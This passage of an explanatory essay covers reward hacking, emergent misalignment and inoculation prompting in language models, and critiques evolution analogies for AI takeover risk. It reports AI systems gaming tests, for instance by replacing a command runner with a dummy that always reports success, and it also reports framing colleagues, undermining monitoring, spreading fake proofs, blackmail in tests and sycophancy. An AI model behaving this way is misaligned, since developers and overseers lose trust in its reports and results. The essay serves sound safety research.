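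Preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and using a technique called inoculation prompting all helped. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training with only chat-like prompts removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but that up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out a task.

The cheating in training was reward hacking, because it earned full reward and defeated the purpose of the tests. Training rewarded the model for code that passed its tests, never for later misconduct such as framing a colleague, so that misconduct was not reward hacking. It is closer to goal misgeneralization but doesn't fully meet the definition, which requires that the rewards in training were correct. Here the model learned to cheat because the reward was faulty, and then generalized badly from what it had learned.

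Inoculation prompting removed most of the wider misconduct while the model went on cheating in training. Developers can therefore act on the generalization separately, which is a good reason to give it a separate name, even though repairing the tests prevents both the cheating and the wider misconduct.

### Replications and a null result

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training environments. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute instead used four openly available models and a set of difficult programming problems. For comparison, they gave some models the same training with the exploits disabled.

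All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the exploits, but other misconduct appeared inconsistently. One small model from the Olmo family framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials, yet gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of Betley's questions. The increase in framing was statistically significant, but the overall effect of cheating was uncertain because the comparison model had also drifted towards misconduct. A larger Olmo model clearly misbehaved more overall than its comparison model. The team replaced the original automated judges, which had sometimes counted a small model's confused or garbled answers as misconduct.

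In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the available exploits in its instructions. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misconduct when they trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in a more varied set of coding environments and let them discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one environment, it replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

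Both models also cheated more in environments they had not trained in, including a chess task. This still counts as reward hacking if the new task has a faulty score to exploit. But this cheating was limited, because the models often tried one trick and gave up when it failed. On the six misconduct tests from MacDiarmid's study, scores stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the models that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models cheated less for a while and then resumed, but their scores on the misconduct tests barely changed.

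Both models could develop emergent misalignment, and did when the researchers trained them on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general character. They also suggest that training on invented documents about reward hacking might lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait with bad associations. That can't be the whole explanation, because MacDiarmid's models also became misaligned when they learned of the exploits from instructions alone. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too weak or too narrow.

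One commenter on their post said that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is. Learning to cheat can lead to wider misconduct, but nobody can yet predict which models and training methods will produce it.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Jose and Stastny reused MacDiarmid's wording, which told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Their inoculated model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. According to Dubiński and colleagues,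 inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in MacDiarmid's study, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, using models that learned from written examples rather than rewards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its expected answer. Some of the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. When tested without this instruction, the models trained with it wrote more correct programs and cheated less than a model trained on the same examples with ordinary prompts. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding a certain programming language, worked much worse.

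In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a toy experiment to show how selective the effect can be. They trained a model on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. If the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

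Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on the model as a whole to change. Suppose a model must choose between Spanish and English, and the training example is in Spanish. Standard training pushes the model towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability it already gives to Spanish. An instruction that calls for Spanish might raise *p* from 0.01 to 0.8, which would reduce the push from 0.99 to 0.2.

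MacDiarmid's team proposed a related explanation for cheating. Before a model is trained to code for reward, it learns from a great deal of human writing to associate cheating with bad character. When it cheats against its developers' wishes, training strengthens behaviour that fits a dishonest assistant, which may make other dishonest behaviour more likely. When its instructions permit the exploit, the same code fits an obedient assistant. Betley and colleagues had seen something similar with insecure code. Models trained on it showed almost no wider misconduct on the usual questions if the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

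Tan and colleagues found direct evidence that the content of the instruction matters. A placebo that resembled one of their working instructions but did not mention flaws in the code failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though a similar attempt with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, was less successful.

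Factors other than the prompt's meaning also matter. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a learned trait can become tied to even a fixed, arbitrary prompt, so that the trait appears less when the prompt is absent. Part of the benefit may therefore come from removing a familiar cue. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a method that gives the model no instruction to interpret. Extra weights attached during training produce the unwanted trait, and this also suppresses the trait later. That result fits the explanation based on surprise better than one that depends on the model interpreting an instruction as permission.

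Permission seems to do more than change a model's opinion of cheating. Jose and Stastny tried to change that opinion beforehand with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended it in debate, but after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

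Documents could still affect what the model learned from cheating. When about 19,000 of them linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, the model reasoned that way more often after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that their documents could create a new association with cheating but couldn't override the existing one with misconduct. They tested only one model, and their documents contained very little text compared with its earlier training data. Still, a developer who relied only on this model's answers about cheating would have expected the wrong result.

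### Misconduct that returns with a cue

An inoculated model may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers when the question used the same unusual formatting as the training examples. They then inoculated ten more models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost stopped identifying as Hitler when the instruction was absent, but did so nearly every time it was present. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the behaviour back.

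Models trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code had a similar weakness. After this training, GPT-4.1 seemed harmless on the usual test questions, but it gave misaligned answers to 7.1 per cent of questions that included wording like that of its training prompts. Standard tests can miss this behaviour because testers don't know which cues to include.

MacDiarmid's method may be less prone to the problem, because the model wrote its own answers under the same instruction used in training. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. When they repeated the training instruction, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on the other model's. Including written reasoning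 in the training examples also reduced the problem in another model. They did not test full reinforcement learning, so the risk in Anthropic's own training remains unclear.

Golechha and colleagues had less success with inoculation. They tried it on their small Olmo model, with one training run for each wording. On two tests, the model misbehaved most after training with inoculating instructions, though with so few runs this may be chance. The model also learned to cheat fastest with the wordings that encouraged cheating. Vili Kohonen argues that inoculation should not be used to fix reward hacking, since it mainly addresses misgeneralization. A developer who wants working code still has to repair the tests.

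### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Each was instructed not to write code to suit particular tests and to report a task it could not complete. Many agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, where a program marked anything that passed the visible tests as accepted.

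| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But acceptance has a large effect, and Vaid also produced that effect without showing agents a cheat. When agents working alone read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such sentence.

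Acceptance seems to act as permission, but the record also supplies a working method, which may be why many agents copied rejected cheats. In inoculation prompting, permission given during training can keep cheating from affecting the rest of a model's behaviour, whereas here permission given during use makes cheating more likely. In both cases, the model's behaviour depends on what the surrounding text implies people want.

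Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem with an empty record when they could still read the earlier part of the conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The influence mostly disappeared with the conversation because the models' weights never changed, whereas training had changed the weights of MacDiarmid's models, so they carried what they had learned into every new conversation.

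Vaid calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking because they exploited a flaw in how a program graded their work. The definition used for MacDiarmid's models requires a reward that drives learning, so under that definition the behaviour is better described as imitation of a cheat. The carry-over is not evidence of goal misgeneralization from training either, because these experiments included no training. Earlier training may have made the models inclined to copy one another, but Vaid did not test where that inclination came from.

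Cheating did not always spread. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when Vaid gave the networks a different problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mainly before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

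Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating on their own. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the proof checker, fake solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and complained. If developers later trained models on such a library, the copied cheating could become lasting behaviour, but Vaid leaves that question open.

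### What the evolutionary analogies would have predicted

The ice cream analogy would have helped predict the first part of MacDiarmid's findings, in which models exploited a faulty reward. It also gives some reason to expect the behaviour to spread to similar cases, since someone who likes one sweet food will try another. But eating sweets is not known to make people more likely to cheat or sabotage their colleagues' work, so the analogy fits Yudelson and Ivanov's null result better than it fits emergent misalignment.

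Contraception is a worse match because it doesn't begin with a mistaken fitness score, whereas MacDiarmid's models earned reward for code that did not work. People who use condoms also mostly keep their old desires, so the example gives researchers no reason to look for sabotage in a model that has learned to cheat on tests.

Neither analogy would have suggested inoculation prompting, because innate reward and genetic fitness don't depend on how the learner understands an act. A stolen biscuit tastes as sweet as one received as a gift, and a child adds to its parents' fitness whatever they thought they were doing. Inoculation depends partly on what a model has already learned about cheating from human writing. Poker players are a closer comparison, since they can bluff every week without becoming liars because everyone at the table has agreed to it. Someone who wins promotion by falsifying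 reports has no such agreement and may come to treat dishonesty as normal. Both learn within a lifetime, but what they learn depends on social rules as well as innate reward.

Vaid likewise explains the copying through social psychology, citing research in which people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The closest human example in debates about evolution is the spread of small families by imitation, which requires no genetic change, just as the copying among Vaid's agents required no change in their weights.

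## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and its use of both analogies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) has become the best-known argument that uses both ice cream and contraception as evidence about AI. "It" is superintelligence, meaning AI smarter and more capable than people. *Book Review*, a sympathetic summary, explains that the title applies to superintelligence built with techniques and in conditions similar to today's. The reviewer agrees but would put "probably" before "dies".

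### The argument in steps

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* both outline the book's argument. The argument has seven steps when combined with what Soares told Clearer Thinking.

1. Natural selection kept the genes of people who left more descendants. It did not make those people want to spread their genes. It gave them desires that usually had that result, such as a liking for sugar and for sex.
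2. Once people had technology, they satisfied these desires in ways that no longer spread genes. They invented ice cream, sucralose and birth control.
3. Someone who knew only what selection had favoured could not have predicted these inventions.
4. Developers also shape an AI from the outside, by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Its preferences will be related to its training in complicated ways that nobody can foresee.
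5. An AI that gains much more power than it had in training will find new ways to satisfy those preferences, and the results will not resemble what its developers wanted.
6. Hardly any preferences are best satisfied by a world full of happy, free people.
7. A superintelligence would use the world's resources for its own ends, and everyone would die as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers will get only one try. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on an AI strong enough to do so.

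Yudkowsky and Soares had both made the comparison with evolution in 2022, in essays that Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* argued that an AI's abilities should carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which correct them, but nothing similar corrects goals that happened to match the trainer's in every case that came up in training. On this account, people were selected only for fitness, yet they learned to land on the Moon while their goals diverged from fitness. Soares's essay on the "sharp left turn", his name for a sudden jump in ability that good behaviour does not keep up with, used the examples of food and condoms to make the same point.

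### Where the argument changes readings

Yudkowsky and Soares separate several kinds of failure in AI. In a passage Hanson quotes, they say that what developers think they are asking for may have no simple relation to what the AI actually gets trained to do, which motivations it develops, or how it fulfils them once it has more power. The first mismatch is a fault in the reward and the second is misgeneralization. The third can occur even when motivations stay the same, because a more powerful agent has new ways to satisfy them.

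The biological examples could be sorted the same way. If we treat a person's lifetime as the training process, ice cream belongs mainly under the first heading, because the brain rewards it. Much contraceptive use belongs under the third, because people have found a new way to satisfy old desires. But Hanson's paraphrase puts ice cream, sucralose and contraception in one list, and Soares did not distinguish their mechanisms when he explained the argument to Clearer Thinking.

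Soares used the two analogies to make different points. He used fast food to show how a small gap between what people pursued and what helped them could become a large one, and birth control to show how little good performance in training reveals about what a mind wants. He imagined two theories of ancient humans, one that they care about reproduction and one that they care about other things. Both predict that cleverer humans will have more children in ancestral conditions, so observing this could not favour either theory. Only behaviour in new conditions could, such as whether people compete for places in sperm banks as they do for places at university. This reasoning is sound whether contraception is classified as reward hacking or as goal misgeneralization.

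Steps 1 to 3 treat natural selection as the training process and fitness as the training signal. The analogy first changes at step 4, when the argument turns to AI. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI trained to win human approval, which discovers that it can get people to express happiness by drugging them. This is reward hacking, because it would score very well on the training signal, and it resembles sucralose only if the signal in the human case is brain reward, *R*. The next example is an AI with a strange internal preference, whose favourite outcome is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar. Here sucralose illustrates goal misgeneralization instead, since the AI may not care about approval at all.

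A second change occurs at step 5, where Soares speaks of humans inventing birth control "when they grow up", as though humanity were one trained mind that later gained power. But the people who invented the pill were new learners, so a single trained product moved into new surroundings only on the selection reading, where that product is the human genome.

The book also describes a hypothetical AI that invents "its own sucralose version of subservience". People keep their reward circuits for life, so a newly invented sweetener can exploit them. A chatbot usually runs without its reward model once training ends. For the comparison to work, the trained network would need an internal equivalent of the tongue that responds to signs of subservience and makes the AI seek more of them. That is possible, but it would be a learned goal and not the original reward signal.

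Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid these changes by using the selection reading throughout. A person with innate tastes then corresponds to a finished AI with learned preferences, and ice cream and condoms are both cases of misgeneralization, so they would not need to distinguish the two. But this version works only if natural selection is a good model of AI training, which most of their critics deny.

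The peacock's tail, another of the book's examples, involves neither reward hacking nor goal misgeneralization. AI Frontiers says the tail seems to run counter to survival, because it makes the bird easier for predators to see and slows its escape. But selection favours reproduction, and a tail that attracts enough mates can raise fitness even if its owner dies younger. The example may show that the results of selection are hard to predict, but it is not a case of a mind departing from what selection favoured.

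### Four strengths of claim

The argument proceeds through four increasingly strong claims, from a modest conclusion about what can happen to a prediction that everyone will die.

| Strength | Claim about AI |
|---|---|
| Existence | Training for a goal can produce a system that does not pursue it |
| Likelihood | Current methods will usually produce such a system |
| Unpredictability | Developers cannot tell in advance what the system will want instead |
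| Catastrophe | What it wants will lead it to kill everyone |

One clear example is enough to establish the existence claim. Ice cream is a poor example, because a person who cared only about fitness might also overeat if their appetite misled them about how much they needed. Sucralose is a better one, because people who know it has almost no calories still want the sweetness, and anyone who only wanted to lose weight could drink water. Contraception is better still when people use it to avoid ever having children, because they know what they are giving up. Men's lack of interest in sperm banks also supports the claim. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the existence claim but holds that evolution can support little more.

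A single case cannot establish how likely an outcome is. The pessimist in Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* calls human evolution our only example of an optimising process that produced general intelligence. Ice cream, sucralose and condoms all belong to that one example, because they come from the history of one species. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads once, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two in three. One case is therefore some evidence, but only if the next toss uses the same coin, and AI training may differ too much from evolution for that to hold.

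The book illustrates step 3, the unpredictability claim, with ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that aliens who knew that our taste buds respond to fat, sugar and salt might predict that humans would like bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and fail to predict ice cream. *And it was surprisingly good* describes how a blogger then served this dish to about ten people. The six who filled in a survey gave both bear fat and ice cream an average of 8.5 out of 10, although the guests were willing volunteers who compared the bear fat with their memory of ice cream. Yudkowsky replied that bear fat is still not a popular treat in supermarkets.

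The aliens would have correctly predicted that humans would like rich, sweet food, but they would have guessed the wrong product. One commenter thought they could have made a closer guess by asking which animals are easy to farm and how much pure fat a stomach can digest. Others answered that this is easy to say in hindsight, and that the aliens would need to know far more about human biology than we know about future AI systems.

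In the discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that this class of failure was predictable. An animal with a limited brain needs detectors for things that usually help it, and each detector can check only a few features, so something new with those features will set off the detector. Erich Grunewald replied that this may account for ice cream and sex with contraception, but not for poetry, chess or monasticism. Lieder's reasoning would have helped developers predict that training ChatGPT on users' approval would lead to flattery, but nobody would have used it to predict the goblins.

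Developers who can predict only the category might still know enough to prevent some failures. Steps 4 to 6 therefore need a stronger kind of unpredictability than the ice cream example provides. For those steps to hold, developers must be unable to make it likely that the AI will want people to live well, as well as unable to guess its favourite product.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend step 6 with another analogy. They suggest that most alien species would not choose a civilisation in which every home contained a prime number of stones, and that most AIs would likewise not choose a future full of happy people. But developers train AIs on human writing and judgements, while the aliens had no comparable training on stones. This training may fail, but it makes human welfare a less arbitrary target than the number of stones in a house.

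Neither the ice cream analogy nor the contraception analogy supports the claim of catastrophe. People who eat too much ice cream mostly harm themselves, and contraception has not stopped the human population from growing. Katja Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, finds humans "weirdly aligned" with natural selection, which in her view simply favours things that tend to exist. Step 7 depends on separate claims about power and resources. AI Frontiers gives the example of orangutans, whose forests people destroy without wishing the animals harm. This example supports the claim that indifference can be deadly, but it applies to AI only if someone has shown that the AI would be indifferent.

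Hanson objects that the argument would condemn any descendants who change, not just AIs. We cannot predict what people in the distant future will want, and they will be far more powerful than we are, so by the same reasoning we should expect them to kill anyone weaker. Some replied that AI may change faster than people, or that human desires are less pliable. Hanson answered that culture also changes people quickly and makes their desires quite pliable.

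A better answer comes from the lifetime reading. Children are born with almost the same reward circuits as their grandparents, so even unfamiliar values will probably grow out of hunger, affection, status and other old drives. An AI does not inherit those circuits. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't give this answer without conceding that someone who knows a learner's reward system can predict a good deal about what it will come to want.

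### What selection was selecting for

Kaj Sotala's objection applies to step 1. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), an essay that Byrnes discusses, Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, while the targets of selection were the traits themselves, such as liking sweet food and wanting sex. People still have those traits, so on this view they turned out much as selection shaped them.

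The optimist in Davis's dialogue makes a similar point with cows. A farmer who breeds from the best milkers is breeding for milk. It would be odd to say the farmer is breeding for fitness, even though fitness in that herd depends on milk. If we describe nature the same way, selection "trained" humans to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease. Most people want to do these things, which looks much more like getting what you train for.

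This is a fair correction to the claim that evolution had one goal and missed it, but it does not remove the problem for developers. Natural selection has no intentions, so either description of it can be defended. Developers, like a farmer who wants milk, have a result in mind. If they reward helpful behaviour because they want people to be better off, and the AI keeps that behaviour after it stops benefiting anyone, they will have the trait they trained without the result they wanted. Contraception illustrates this possibility whether we call fitness the target or only the measure.

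*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that developers using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a neural network, resemble dog breeders more than they resemble natural selection. Breeders choose the animals' surroundings and which behaviour to reward. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and they respond strongly to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

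Breeding can also go wrong. Davis's pessimist mentions hens chosen because they laid the most eggs in their coop. Their descendants were more aggressive and made their neighbours less productive. Insects bred for small populations ate larvae instead of having fewer young. The optimist replies that these results surprise only breeders who haven't thought carefully about what they are selecting for. A hen can beat her neighbours by laying more eggs or by bullying them, and the breeder's score did not distinguish the two.

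Dogs are therefore good evidence that deliberate selection can produce friendly animals, but they have never had the power to rebuild the world around them. The selective-breeding post admits that superintelligent dogs might replace humans with more devoted owners. But a breeder could keep selecting for friendliness as the dogs became cleverer, and developers could do the same with AI. Steps 5 and 7 raise the question of whether this would keep working, which no breeding programme has tested.

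### What developers control

Quintin Pope, who denies that ice cream shows a failure of generalization, rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training at step 4. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) first argues that selection controls little of what a person learns. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the genome once. Selection also cannot intervene when a child starts to learn something that will not help the child's genes.

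Pope argues that developers would repeat this only if they foolishly built a learner whose own reward did not include human values, gave it billions of times more training than the process that designed it, and left it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other manufacturers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

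The second condition does look specific to evolution, and it matters most to the prediction Pope mainly disputes, that AI ability will suddenly leap. The other two are matters of degree. A reward model trained on approval reflects human values only imperfectly, and a company may leave an AI agent working alone for a long time because supervision is expensive. Pope sees more risk in AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, since the feedback could carry them away from human values. He thinks this risk is manageable, partly because training a model to do something mainly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar circumstances. But MacDiarmid's models learned to cheat on coding tests and then undermined monitoring, so "similar" can cover more than developers expect.

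Davis's optimist also argues that developers can give far more feedback than natural selection did. Selection's only feedback was which genes became more common, so many different minds could have met that criterion. Developers can supply billions of examples of the exact output they want, which leaves much less room for strange drives. They can also penalise a chatbot for moving far from the model they started with.

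Dense supervision helps only if the examples distinguish the intended goal from other goals the model could learn. In the letter-A experiment, every reward was accurate, but some models still learned just to choose A. Anthropic's researchers found that examples of good behaviour in dilemmas much like their test did little to improve Claude's behaviour, while a much smaller set of examples of advice to people facing dilemmas worked well. Developers have far more control than natural selection had, but they still have to find out which examples work.

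The pessimist in the dialogue thinks such progress is much too small. If a good future requires 100 bits of information about an AI's goals, he argues, ordinary training will not supply them. Each bit halves the range of possibilities, so 100 bits would pick out about one possibility in 10^30. He compares relying on ordinary training to trying to recover Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. The optimist doubts the target is so narrow, and asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction were not exactly right. Neither can derive the figure of 100 bits from evolution, so the size of the target remains open.

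### Using evidence from AI instead

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) objects more generally to relying on any analogy when direct evidence is available. Most wars cause fewer than a million casualties, which is useful when guessing about a war that has not started. But it would be absurd to use that fact to estimate the casualties of a war already under way, because even poor reports from the war would be better evidence. Similarly, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to AI in 2005, when there were no comparable systems to study, but researchers can now train models and observe how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

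One commenter replied that the real argument never depended on evolution, which is just one piece of evidence for it. The argument is that training a complicated system to score well does not reveal how the system does it, and so does not reveal what it will do in other situations. The reply is correct, and CoinRun is now better evidence than evolution, because it involves a neural network and researchers could change the training to see what happened.

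Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having almost no such evidence. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Like Pope, they argue that gradient descent is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because both adjust the connections that determine behaviour. They conclude that "you do get what you train for", and give the example of a child raised where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, who will very probably come to think so too.

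They also examine the evidence in the book's online appendix, which includes Claude blackmailing people in tests, ChatGPT becoming sycophantic and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares regard these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are recognizably human. Anthropic later found that Claude seemed to act out familiar stories about AI in its blackmail tests, which fits this interpretation fairly well. But human motives are not necessarily safe, and one commenter on their essay remarked that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous.

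Barnett and colleagues object in their title that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any observation. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot trained to seem friendly will seem friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. Many motives could explain the biscuits, but an intent to murder is implausible without specific evidence.

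We can judge a colleague from a lifetime's experience of other people, but we have no such experience of superintelligence. Soares is right that good behaviour in training cannot distinguish between his two theories. Barnett and colleagues are right that good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is evidence, even if the AI could not have taken over in any of those situations. The theory's prediction that systems will often learn proxies when the training data allow it can be tested. In the letter-A experiment, some models did so, while others mostly went on solving the problems. Such experiments can show how likely misgeneralization is under particular methods, but they can't yet show what an AI would do if nobody could stop it.

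### Ev comes back

Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism but thinks the human story still contains a warning. He replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary designer who wrote humans' innate drives 100,000 years ago and then left. Ev corresponds to the programmers, a human lifetime to AI training, and an adult to a trained AI that keeps learning. Because Ev writes the reward function, the comparison still uses the lifetime reading, and fitness is the purpose she meant the rewards to serve.

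When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sweet food and want sex, but she is surprised by what else she finds. Some people care intensely about their tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others have altered drives they disliked, by taking Ozempic to reduce hunger or hormonal contraceptives to prevent pregnancy. People also satisfy the drives she gave them in ways she never considered. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, and they now explore imaginary worlds in video games without leaving the house.

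Ice cream and the pill belong to different groups in this story. Ice cream is an invention that triggers Ev's reward for sweetness more strongly than fruit does, and Byrnes thinks people generally drift towards such inventions. He thinks our strongest values have mostly escaped this so far because technology cannot yet exploit the social instincts behind them very well, and he worries that AI companions will change that. The pill is an example of people changing a part of Ev's design that they did not want. A developer who looked only for exploited rewards would miss this kind of change.

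Byrnes thinks humans surprised Ev because they changed their own surroundings. The other animals she designed also behave in ways she did not expect, but usually because something outside them has changed, such as the climate. Humans think of new ideas, keep those that make sense and build on them, and each round gives them options that Ev never tested. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes expects advanced AI to learn in this open-ended way too, and so to create situations that its training did not cover. This happens more than once, unlike a sudden leap in ability, and that difference is part of his answer to Pope.

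The story supports the claim that designers may be surprised by the outcome, but not that the outcome will be disastrous. Byrnes points out that Ev is fictional and could have had many different aims. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on whether she had cared about DNA in particular. Her original design wouldn't settle which. Real developers do have aims, so some surprises will be bad for them, but the story doesn't show how many.

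One objection is that Ev was careless and could have predicted much of what surprised her. Byrnes hopes that AI programmers will do better, but he expects some of them to be careless too. He also thinks that the actions open to an advanced AI will be much harder to predict than ice cream seems in hindsight.

Byrnes takes more seriously another objection, that developers can watch their AI, whereas Ev was absent for 100,000 years. Testing an AI before release helps less than it might seem, because the AI will later have ideas that it did not have during the test. Byrnes compares this to predicting the future of humanity from what people have done so far. But if people supervise the AI during use, by checking what it is doing, examining its internal workings and correcting it as new options appear, they can state their wishes about each option before the AI acts on it. An AI that wants to be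 helpful could also ask when it is unsure. People know that they oppose a super-plague without knowing how to make one, so their preferences can guide an AI more capable than they are.

This weakens the comparison considerably, but only as long as people supervise the AI and it accepts correction. Byrnes doubts that people will be able to stay involved in every step and remains mostly pessimistic. OpenAI noticed the sycophantic version of ChatGPT within days and replaced it, which Ev could not have done. OpenAI succeeded partly because the fault was visible and the model could not resist being replaced.

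Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will lose the ability to find and correct an AI's faults once it is strong enough, and that a slow approach would not help. They compare AIs to unfriendly dragons, which will burn their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that between a harmless system and one that could defeat humanity, there will be many that can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Microsoft is already like this, since nobody can easily switch it off but it cannot take over the world. Developers could find and correct faults in such systems. How much this would help depends on whether those faults are the same ones that would matter later.
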